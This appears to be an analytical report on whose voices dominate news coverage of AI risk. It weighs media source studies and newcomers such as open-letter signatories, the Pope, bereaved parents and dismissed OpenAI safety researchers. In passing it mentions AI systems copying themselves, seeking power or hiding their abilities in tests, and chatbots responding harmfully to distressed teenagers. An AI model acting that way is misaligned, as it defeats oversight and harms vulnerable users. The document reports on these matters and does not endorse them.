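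Barakat does not say how many articles the sample contained, so it is hard to judge how much a few big stories affected the result. At least one article, about a court dismissing X's lawsuit against a group that studies online hate, was only loosely about AI. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that campaigns for a wider range of voices in the technology debate. *Our questions of the year* (Computer Says Maybe, 2024), from the firm's newsletter, presents the full report as a first step towards changing the balance. The firm's campaigning is a reason to want a second count by somebody else, though it is not evidence that Barakat's count is wrong.

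In Germany, business had no such lead over science. For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles on text-generating AI published between November 2022 and April 2024. The articles came from ten newspapers and magazines, including the tabloid *Bild*, the weekly *Der Spiegel* and several regional papers. A program found people's names in the articles, and a researcher then coded everyone quoted directly or indirectly. They identified 1,247 speakers who had commented on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

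Businesspeople and scientists each made up 30 per cent of these speakers, politicians and officials 12 per cent, and people from education and from culture about 6 per cent each. The total of 1,247 counts people once for each article that quotes them, so Elon Musk accounts for 33 and Sam Altman for 32. No individual came close to dominating the coverage, and 83 per cent of the people quoted appeared in only one article.

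The 30 per cent for business probably overstates the AI industry's role, because it includes companies that only use the technology. From July to September 2023, more than half of the businesspeople spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it. Barakat counted only commercial technology, so the gap between the two studies is, if anything, wider than the difference between 67 and 30 per cent. The *New York Times* covers Silicon Valley as a domestic industry, which may explain part of the gap.

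Lüders and colleagues were surprised to find so few politicians, because earlier research on Covid-19 and climate change had found many more. They suggest that coverage of language models was still driven by fascination with something new, and that politicians may have been unsure who was responsible for regulating a global technology. If so, there was little of the official debate that Bennett expected reporters to follow.

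### Building AI, studying it and judging it

Lüders and colleagues also sorted speakers into three main types of expertise, because knowing where people work tells you little about what they know. People with performative expertise can build AI applications but may not be able to explain how the technology works. People with epistemic expertise use scientific methods to investigate and explain it. People with moral expertise have studied AI closely enough to judge its uses and consequences, but do not build it.

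Different questions about AI risk call for different types of sources. Someone who studies chatbots is a good source on whether they can deceive their users. But whether an employer should let software rank job applicants is partly a moral question, on which an engineer has no special authority.

| Type of expertise | Times quoted | Share of all experts | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative (building AI) | 301 | 41% | Mostly people from AI and software companies |
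| Moral (judging AI) | 182 | 25% | About half scientists, the rest including writers and consumer advocates |
| Epistemic (studying AI) | 150 | 20% | Almost all scientists |

By this measure, business and science were no longer balanced, as people who build AI were quoted twice as often as people who study it. Of the 372 scientists in the sample, only 147, or about 40 per cent, contributed epistemic expertise. Many of the others discussed AI's effects on society or described their own use of it. Lüders and colleagues conclude that critics were wrong to assume economic interests dominated the German debate, but that the debate lacked independent assessments of how the technology works.

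The figure for builders depends heavily on a coding rule. Lüders and colleagues illustrate it with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who called AI probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on. They would code him as an expert in building AI because Google develops it, although his remark contains no technical knowledge. They would probably have coded a novelist who said the same thing as "other". The 41 per cent is therefore a much better measure of how often people from AI developers spoke than of how often they explained anything about building AI.

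One coder did the main coding. When a second coder repeated part of it, the two agreed on the type of expertise less often than researchers usually require for firm conclusions. Lüders and colleagues call their findings on this point tentative.

In the first months after ChatGPT's launch, the newspapers mostly quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects but had no special knowledge of it, such as teachers or writers. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, builders made up 35 per cent of speakers, moral experts 18 per cent, and users and affected people 15 per cent. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter led journalists to see language models as a possibly dangerous technology that needed expert assessment, rather than as a handy tool.

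The evidence for this is thin. The April figures rest on about 131 speakers, 24 of them moral experts. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 only two weeks before the month began. The change did not last, as moral experts overtook builders from July to September 2023, and Lüders and colleagues knew of no event that could explain it. If the mix can shift that much without an obvious cause, the letter may not have caused the April shift.

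### Who spoke in early 2026, and whom people trust

The broadest recent count comes from *Perceptions of AI*, which Sanchis (2026) wrote for CARMA, a company that sells media measurement to communications departments. The analysis covers 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories published from January to June 2026.

| Group | Share of commentators |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | 30% |
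| Other senior executives | 25% |
| Regulators | 22% |
| Academics | 14% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 3% |
| Creators | 3% |
| Journalists | 2% |
| Unions | 1% |

These shares come from a chart that contradicts the summary of the same report. Chief executives made up "almost half" of commentators according to the summary, but 30 per cent according to the chart. Including other executives raises the chart's share to 55 per cent, which does not match the summary either. Company leaders spoke more than anyone else on either figure, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

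Reporters seldom quoted unions, even though job losses made up 13 per cent of the objections to AI in the articles, more than any other category except general ethical concerns. They may have quoted individual employees, but the chart has no category for them.

Sanchis also ranks ten men who head technology companies by their share of the attention the group received. Musk had 30 per cent, Altman 28 per cent and Dario Amodei 17 per cent. Musk's share in Germany was much lower, at less than 3 per cent, mostly because it was calculated as a share of everyone quoted.

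The people reporters quote most are not those the public trusts most. CARMA surveyed people in 19 countries and asked, "When forming your opinion about AI, whose voices do you trust?" Respondents trusted academics most. Almost half trusted journalists, and chief executives were among the least trusted. American polls also found low trust in AI company leaders. Coverage that featured chief executives was the most positive about AI, and coverage that featured journalists was the most negative.

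Sanchis infers that audiences value expertise and independence over optimism. This is a sensible guess, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons. Most countries contributed 300 respondents, too few for a precise national figure, and the pooled result gives South Africa the same weight as Indonesia, which has far more people. Respondents also rated groups rather than particular speakers. Somebody who trusts "academics" may be thinking of an independent professor, but the academics who appeared most often in the news before 2019 usually had company ties. Readers who do not know about those ties may think these academics are more independent than they are.

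### When only developers speak

The choice of sources may matter most when a reporter quotes nobody outside the project. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded whether each article stressed the benefits of AI or its drawbacks, including risks and technical failings, and whether the sources had a stake in the product discussed. University researchers describing their own system counted as having a stake, as did company staff.

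| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the speakers' positions influence how an article presents AI. This is likely, but the table cannot show how large the influence is, because the subject of a story affects both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a new product will call the developer, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match will call lawyers and campaigners. The product story would probably be more positive even if neither article quoted anyone.

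Journalists can also criticise the product themselves. Among articles whose only sources had a stake in the product, 38 per cent in the *New York Times* still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*. The reporters gave their own negative opinions in these articles. A newspaper that quotes many developers may therefore be more critical than one would expect from its sources.

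Officials and activists appeared mostly in critical articles. Of the 35 articles that cited government figures or politicians, 63 per cent mainly stressed AI's drawbacks, as did seven of the eight that cited activists. Activists could have had little effect on the overall tone, since they did not appear in 96 per cent of all the articles. Former employees of technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after a dispute over AI ethics, appeared in 32 articles, of which 56 per cent mainly stressed drawbacks.

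### Why the counts do not form a trend

These studies counted different things, so comparing them by date cannot show whether industry's share of the debate has risen or fallen since 2018.

| Study | Outlets and period | Unit of counting | Business | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six in Britain, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three in the United States, 2021–22 | Articles that cite at least one such person | 75% | 64% (experts outside companies) |
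| Lüders and colleagues | Ten in Germany, 2022–24 | Speakers, counted once per article | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% (technology only) | Part of the other 33% |
| Sanchis | 500 in 45 countries and territories, early 2026 | Commentators | 55% (executives only) | 14% |

Comparing the British study with Barakat's suggests that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, but comparing it with the German study suggests that the share fell slightly.

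A group's share of quoted sources can vary widely with the unit of counting. In an invented example, 100 articles each quote the same chief executive and two professors, and no professor appears twice. Vicsek and colleagues counted the share of articles that cite each group, which would give business 100 per cent. The German study counted each speaker once per article, which would give business 100 of 300 appearances, or 33 per cent. Counting each person only once in the whole collection would give business one of 201 people, or 0.5 per cent.

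The categories differ too. Lüders and colleagues counted anyone from a profit-making organisation as business, while Barakat counted only technology companies. CARMA's chart has a category for executives but none for engineers. Lüders and colleagues also left out articles on AI that did not mention language models, so their count excludes any debate in those articles on subjects such as medical AI or robots.

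Outlets within one country also differ. In the American study, 58 per cent of *Wall Street Journal* articles stressed the benefits of AI, twice the share at the *Washington Post*. Almost half of the articles in the sample came from the *Journal*, so a sample with fewer of them would have been less positive about AI. To find a trend, researchers would need to apply the same rules to the same outlets year after year, and none of these studies did so.

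### Does industry lead the debate?

Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, argued that industry leads the debate and that journalists often take its claims at face value. Besides his own British study, he cited Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media. He also cited a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage assessed AI positively and treated it as an economic subject. Many technologists believe the opposite and complain of relentless stories about killer robots. Nielsen accepted that such stories exist but thought they were a minority.

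Much of his evidence predates ChatGPT, as he acknowledges, and coverage has changed since. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose after ChatGPT launched. In CARMA's data, optimistic coverage outweighed negative coverage in the first half of 2026, but the negative share had grown since 2025.

Even the older coverage was more sceptical than his argument implies. Vicsek and colleagues found few grand promises about AI in the three American newspapers. These were usually only a sentence or two long and came from people developing the technology. Articles about AI falling short of its promises were more common, and several criticised hype directly. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three, also published criticism of hype.

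Being quoted also does not guarantee favourable coverage. About 11 per cent of the coverage of chief executives and AI that CARMA analysed was linked to layoffs. Of those articles, 52 per cent were negative and 18 per cent positive, although many of the executives talked about retraining and higher productivity. A count of sources would include all of these articles as examples of industry being quoted, regardless of their tone.

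Organisations other than companies also try to influence reporters. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes AI companies and their critics as battling for control of the narrative in the news media. Funding for reporting may affect which stories a newsroom has the staff to pursue, but it does not show up in a count of sources. It also differs from companies' influence, because companies supply quotations and announcements every day.

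The evidence that companies influence what becomes news is stronger than the evidence that they control what the news says about them. In Britain in 2018, most articles about AI started from something a company had done, and the Tow Center found that coverage of ChatGPT increased when companies announced products. Critics who respond to an announcement are heard, but on a subject the company has chosen. This matters for AI risk because companies are unlikely to make announcements about harms they would rather not discuss.

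Coverage also extends beyond business. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

### Sources on existential risk

Studies that count sources on existential risk alone are hard to find. Before ChatGPT there were few sources to count, since only a few of the 208 American articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The closest is a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, in which Horváthová (2025) set out to identify who promoted the idea of existential risk in British news and whose views were missing.

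Horváthová used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects and reinforces power. She added articles to her selection until new ones stopped yielding new themes. This method works well for finding the range of arguments but not for measuring how often each kind of speaker appears, because an unusual article is as likely to be chosen as a typical one. She states that her left-wing politics and doubts about the media's independence shaped her questions. Her collection ends on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement appeared, so it can include very little of the coverage that followed.

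Roe and Perkins, cited by Horváthová, found that 37 per cent of British headlines about AI in the first five months of 2023 warned of impending danger, the most common theme. But headlines often do not name who gave the warning, and the danger may be fraud rather than extinction.

General counts of sources cannot fill the gap, because they sort speakers by employer, not by what they say. Altman is in the same category whether he is launching a product or warning of extinction. In CARMA's chart, Amodei's warnings about catastrophe count towards the chief executives' share, as does another executive's promise of higher profits. Geoffrey Hinton would be hard to classify because he is a university professor who worked for Google until 2023. A useful count would need to record what each quotation is about and the speaker's past and present ties to companies.

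The mix of speakers may be different for existential risk. Academics wrote most of the few articles on long-term risks in the Swedish opinion pages, but they make up a much smaller share of sources in the general counts of speakers. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can send an opinion article to a newspaper, whereas reporters choose whom to call.

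## How do new commentators get a hearing?

CARMA's chart of who spoke about AI in early 2026 has categories for executives, regulators and academics, but none that fits a prince, a pope or a grieving parent, though all three have spoken about AI risk to large audiences. How they reached those audiences matters because people who rely on a campaign for a platform may only repeat its message, which people with evidence or a following have less need to do. Most of the well-documented cases are American.

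### Famous names on an open letter

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed warnings in 2023, signed the statement. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists two evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

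The famous names shaped the coverage. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) lists the scientists last in its headline. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) pictured Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon, but no scientist.

The celebrities added little to the argument. Harry said that AI should serve humanity and not replace it, which most AI executives would also say. But the list showed that people who agree on almost nothing else could agree on this. Hinton and Bengio could not have shown that alone, and a conservative who distrusts universities may listen more to Bannon than to either of them.

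Signatories did not all describe the demand in the same way. They had signed a call for a "prohibition", but Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. The institute overstated public support. It released a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, wrongly concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", when the 95 per cent included everyone who wanted a little more regulation and everyone who had no opinion.

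More than 1,000 people had signed by launch day, and the Future of Life Institute later listed about 134,000 signatures on its website. The companies continued developing AI, as they had after the 2023 letter.

A month before the superintelligence statement, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 people called for international "red lines" on AI, limits that no developer may cross, to be in place and enforced by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of the three companies' chief executives. The call did not say what the lines should be. Many of the same people had signed a more specific statement a year earlier, which proposed banning AI systems from copying themselves, seeking power, carrying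 out cyberattacks on their own or hiding their abilities in tests. Leaving out the details probably attracted more signatures, but it left governments with nothing definite to accept or reject. Transformer expected little to come of the call because the American government opposed international rules. In September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Dario Amodei was still proposing talks on an international agreement.

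Prince Harry was still in the news on AI eleven months after he signed. In September 2026 he told the Clinton Global Initiative, a meeting of politicians and charities in New York, that AI development should slow down. Tanno (2026), in *Prince Harry calls AI the ‘ultimate sycophant’*, reports that he spoke mainly about children who form attachments to chatbots. This was closer to his earlier campaigning, since his 2024 speech to the same meeting was about social media. On the wider danger he relied on others, saying that even the people building the systems were giving warnings. Fame can also draw attention to things other than a speaker's argument, and CNN's report of the speech also covered a faulty teleprompter and tension in the royal family.

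The campaign needed Bannon more than he needed it. He was already attacking AI companies on his own programme, *War Room*, and in the summer before he signed, he had opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV already had a public platform, and in May 2026 he shared it with an AI company. Within days of his election a year earlier, he had told the cardinals that AI was part of the reason he chose his name. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution in 1891 with an encyclical, a formal papal letter, on labour and human dignity. On 25 May 2026, Leo XIV published his own first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He presented it himself, which no pope had done before, and sat on a panel with theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

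The encyclical is mostly about power. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026), Leo argues that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data. He wants strong laws and oversight before the technology advances further, and he objects to private companies controlling so much of the world's computing power. He also writes about war, addiction and work. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* leads with his demand that AI be "disarmed".

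Leo frames the issue differently from the scientists' warnings. The 2023 extinction statement named a danger but nobody responsible for it, while Leo names a few companies and very rich people. He proposes limiting their power, which would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived.

Olah's presence drew criticism before the encyclical came out because it seemed to signal Vatican approval of one company. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, said the partnership made him nervous and that AI companies would love to "co-opt religious communities". Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that those who create a technology are responsible for it, so the Church has to talk to them. People on all sides of this dispute commonly had ties to industry. Carozza chairs the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Charles Camosy, a theologian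 quoted in the same article as Carozza, had co-written a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

The Philadelphia Inquirer suspects that Anthropic influenced the encyclical, because one passage says that AI "grows" on a structure that programmers build, and Anthropic describes its technology in the same way. This is weak evidence, since many researchers use the comparison, including some of Anthropic's harshest critics. The encyclical also attacks concentrated power, which suggests that Anthropic did not secure a lenient text. The company may still have benefited from its co-founder being photographed with the Pope.

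Pope Leo is likely to be heard on AI again. The day after signing the encyclical, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which shares the encyclical's name. Downs would have expected the commission to outlast the news coverage. Nobody seems to have measured whether the encyclical changed what Catholics think about AI.

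### Parents in court and in the Senate

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent, who testified anonymously, told a Senate subcommittee what had happened to their children.

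These parents first gained a public hearing through the courts, then a larger one in the Senate. They had help with both. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal campaign group, worked on both lawsuits, and the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation critical of technology companies, advised on them. But the evidence was the parents' own, so they were not just speaking for these groups. Their children's conversations with the chatbots showed in detail how a product on sale to the public had responded to a teenager in distress, something outside researchers could seldom see.

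A complaint in a lawsuit is only one side's account. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and argued that he had got around its safety measures. In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

The parents had a more visible effect on products than most commentators did. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies also faced pressure from lawsuits, senators and bad publicity, so it is impossible to say how much the testimony contributed. Both could make these changes without slowing the development of more capable models, which may be one reason they acted so quickly.

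A year after the hearing, others were telling the parents' story. In his September 2026 speech, Prince Harry referred to a lawsuit alleging that chatbots had contributed to the deaths of teenagers. The Future of Life Institute had also taken up the subject. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots, according to a notice published alongside Hardin's press release.

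### Employees who resign or lose their jobs

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk, and to let them speak publicly when internal channels fail. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed the letter in full. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

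Several people who left OpenAI around that time were still being heard a year later, though in different roles. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might escape human control, which reached a large audience in April 2025. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, went to Anthropic, and his colleague Ilya Sutskever founded his own AI company. Former employees who join a competitor still have inside knowledge, but they also have a stake in the competitor's success.

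Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that an insider can now reach a large audience without going through an editor. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter on X had more than 100 million views within days. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. Newspapers and broadcasters then covered the reaction. By 11 September, three days after he resigned, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, were describing the letter's effect on Congress.

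Unlike Coxon, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang did not choose when to leave or what to say. OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety team, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. Wang was a programme manager.

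OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details.

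The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of them said. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

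OpenAI also suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to a later report in the Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely.

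The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have had a rule that the researchers broke, and the dismissals may also have frightened colleagues who want to talk to outside evaluators. The researchers' letter says current employees had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI could do more than the researchers to resolve the dispute because it has the evidence from its investigation, but publishing that evidence might reveal the information the company wants to protect.

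Being fired by OpenAI gave three safety researchers a much larger audience than their work had. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, covered the dispute for American public radio, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) took it to a general audience. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three had shared and why that justified firing them. The researchers brought two specific demands to the debate: that OpenAI keep its models' behaviour open to close monitoring, and that it honour a promise to place outside auditors inside the company. Politicians can check whether a company has met these demands more easily than they can check a warning that everyone may die. It is too soon to know whether the three will still be heard a year later.

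### Podcasters and authors

Dwarkesh Patel started a podcast as a student in 2020 and built an audience with interviews several hours long, including with the heads of AI companies. He does not work in AI research, but many researchers listen to him, so his views on the speed of progress are news in the industry. In June 2025 he argued that AI able to do most human work was not close, because models could not learn on the job as people do. He reversed much of this on 13 November 2026 in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

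Patel's change of mind was useful because he had stated his earlier view in public and said what changed it, so listeners could judge his reason. It was not new evidence, since anyone could read about the mathematics. He also gives time to people who disagree. Two weeks after the essay, he published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil estimated that work would be fully automated around 2040. An evening news presenter would struggle to explain such a disagreement in three minutes. However, Patel's guests come largely from the industry and the circles around it, and his sponsors have included Labelbox, which sells training data to AI developers.

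Books give their authors a reason to appear on many programmes at once. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became a bestseller in September 2025. Yudkowsky had been making its argument for about two decades. The *New York Times* printed a scathing review, while the *Guardian*'s reviewer took the argument seriously. The actor Stephen Fry praised the book on its cover, and within weeks he had signed the red-lines call and the superintelligence statement.

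The book argues that a superintelligent system would develop goals of its own, could defeat people who stood in its way, and would be too complex to control. Morris (2026), in *VET*, objects that the book makes this case through thought experiments and puts the chance of extinction at close to 100 per cent. Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who has also led research at Google DeepMind, sorts public claims about AI by three questions: whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast it will improve and spread.

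| Narrative | Good or bad | How well AI works | Speed of change | An example Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very good | Very well | Fast | Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Doom | Very bad | Very well | Fast | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very bad | Badly | Slow | *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | Neutral to good | Moderately well | Slow | *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

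The authors in the table have argued for different positions. Bender and Hanna agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI companies are dangerous but think the technology barely works. Morris argues that the media favour more extreme positions, which would explain why Normalcy gets less coverage. But the research she cites is about emotional and negative content in general, and she does not count articles on AI. She also calls catastrophe from AI extremely unlikely without giving a source for the probability, which is what she and the book's authors disagree about.

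Yudkowsky and Soares remained part of the debate after the publicity tour. Nine months after their book was published, Morris treated it as the main statement of its position, and in July 2026 journalists and bloggers asked Soares for his opinion of "Pacing the Frontier". Authors backed by an institute can reappear more easily than someone like Coxon, who had only a social media account and a story.

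### Protest groups

Protesters have to create their own platform, usually by demonstrating outside an AI company's offices. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, held its first demonstration that May outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. In June 2025, its British supporters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind in London. They accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without full information on safety testing. That August, 60 British members of parliament made the same complaint in an open letter. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

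This is one of the clearer cases of newcomers adding something to the argument. Few journalists had compared the release with the promise until campaigners did. The issue was whether a company had published what it said it would, so readers could understand it without having a view on extinction.

Other protesters drew attention by going on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, of the American group Stop AI, went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would stop releasing more powerful models if other companies did the same. Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown a year later, but they cited events at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the hunger strikers influenced them.

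Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members. The blockade has invited the unflattering coverage that Bennett expected for protesters who break the law. Violence increases that risk. A man attacked Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, which Morris cites as an example of what extreme warnings may inspire. After such an attack, peaceful protesters are likely to spend their interviews condemning it.

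### Who pays for the voices?

Companies, their critics and charitable foundations all fund some of what the public hears about AI. The sums are large, even excluding election spending.

| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | Gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | Cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million |
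| Ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar | Humanity AI, grants to give the public more influence over AI, from 2025 | $500 million over five years |
| Build American AI, a group tied to AI investors and executives | Advertising for a single national AI policy, from November 2025 | $10 million |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Grants to help American newspapers use AI, 2024 | Up to $10 million, half of it in credits for their own software |
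| OpenAI | Grant to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, 2023 | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in software credits |

Adding up these amounts does not show which side has more. Buterin's gift has to pay for many years of the institute's work, including research the public never sees. The foundations' money covers far more than commentary. Software credits cost a company much less than their stated value. The table also omits product advertising, which far exceeds everything in it and presents AI as useful and safe without mentioning the debate.

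Individual creators receive smaller sums but may depend on them more. CNBC reported in February 2026 that companies including Google and Microsoft were paying some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for months of promoting AI products. On the other side, in late 2025 the campaign group ControlAI sponsored a video about losing control of AI by SciShow, a science channel with millions of subscribers. The Future of Life Institute announced a "multimillion dollar" advertising campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. American rules require creators to disclose paid product endorsements, but it is less clear that the rules cover paid opinions about policy.

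In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show popular in the technology industry, and promised to leave editorial decisions to its hosts. Outsiders can't easily test that promise, because the most likely effect of ownership is that hosts will choose not to ask certain questions.

Critics of the industry fund journalists as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work at established news organisations, and its 2025 fellows received stipends of about $50,000. Its donors have included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing existential risk. Tarbell says its donors have no say over coverage, and the recipients of OpenAI's grants say the same about OpenAI. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which reported on the red-lines call. Axios, whose reporters covered the warnings of 2024 and 2026, has accepted money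 from OpenAI to open local newsrooms. Neither outlet's funding shows that a particular article is wrong, but a reader who discounts one outlet for its funding should discount the other too.

Funding also links some critics of AI companies to people who run them. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded a competitor to OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents from several non-profit critics, including the institute, to find out whether Musk was backing them. The critics called this intimidation. OpenAI had a legitimate question about a competitor's influence, but a small organisation that has to hire lawyers to answer it may hesitate before making its next public statement.

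### Do newcomers widen the debate?

The strongest evidence that newcomers repeat a few organisers' messages comes from open letters. Hinton, Bengio, Fry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson signed both major calls of autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute organised one of them and the 2023 pause letter. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the superintelligence statement seven months before the encyclical appeared. A newspaper reader who sees a scientist, an actor and a priest say similar things might think they reached their views separately, when all three signed the same text.

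Signatories who share an organiser can still be sincere. Bannon and Rice had little to gain from appearing on a list together, and nobody has shown that the institute paid signatories. Campaigns also find people who already agree with them. A better criticism is that the public learns little more about AI from a list of 1,000 names than from a list of 100.

The parents, the dismissed researchers and PauseAI all supplied facts that the debate would otherwise have lacked, but each had a narrow subject. None of them could say much about whether superintelligence is near, and on that question it is partly fair to object that newcomers lack expertise. But the objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Lüders and colleagues distinguished between building AI, studying it and judging its uses, and the Pope is as entitled as any engineer to an opinion on its uses. Patel has no formal expertise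 in any of the three, yet his listeners hear more technical detail than most newspaper readers do.

Experts also disagree with each other. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about powerful AI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. LeCun thought the language models of the time were a technological dead end. Anyone who listened only to leading researchers would still have had to choose between LeCun and Hinton.

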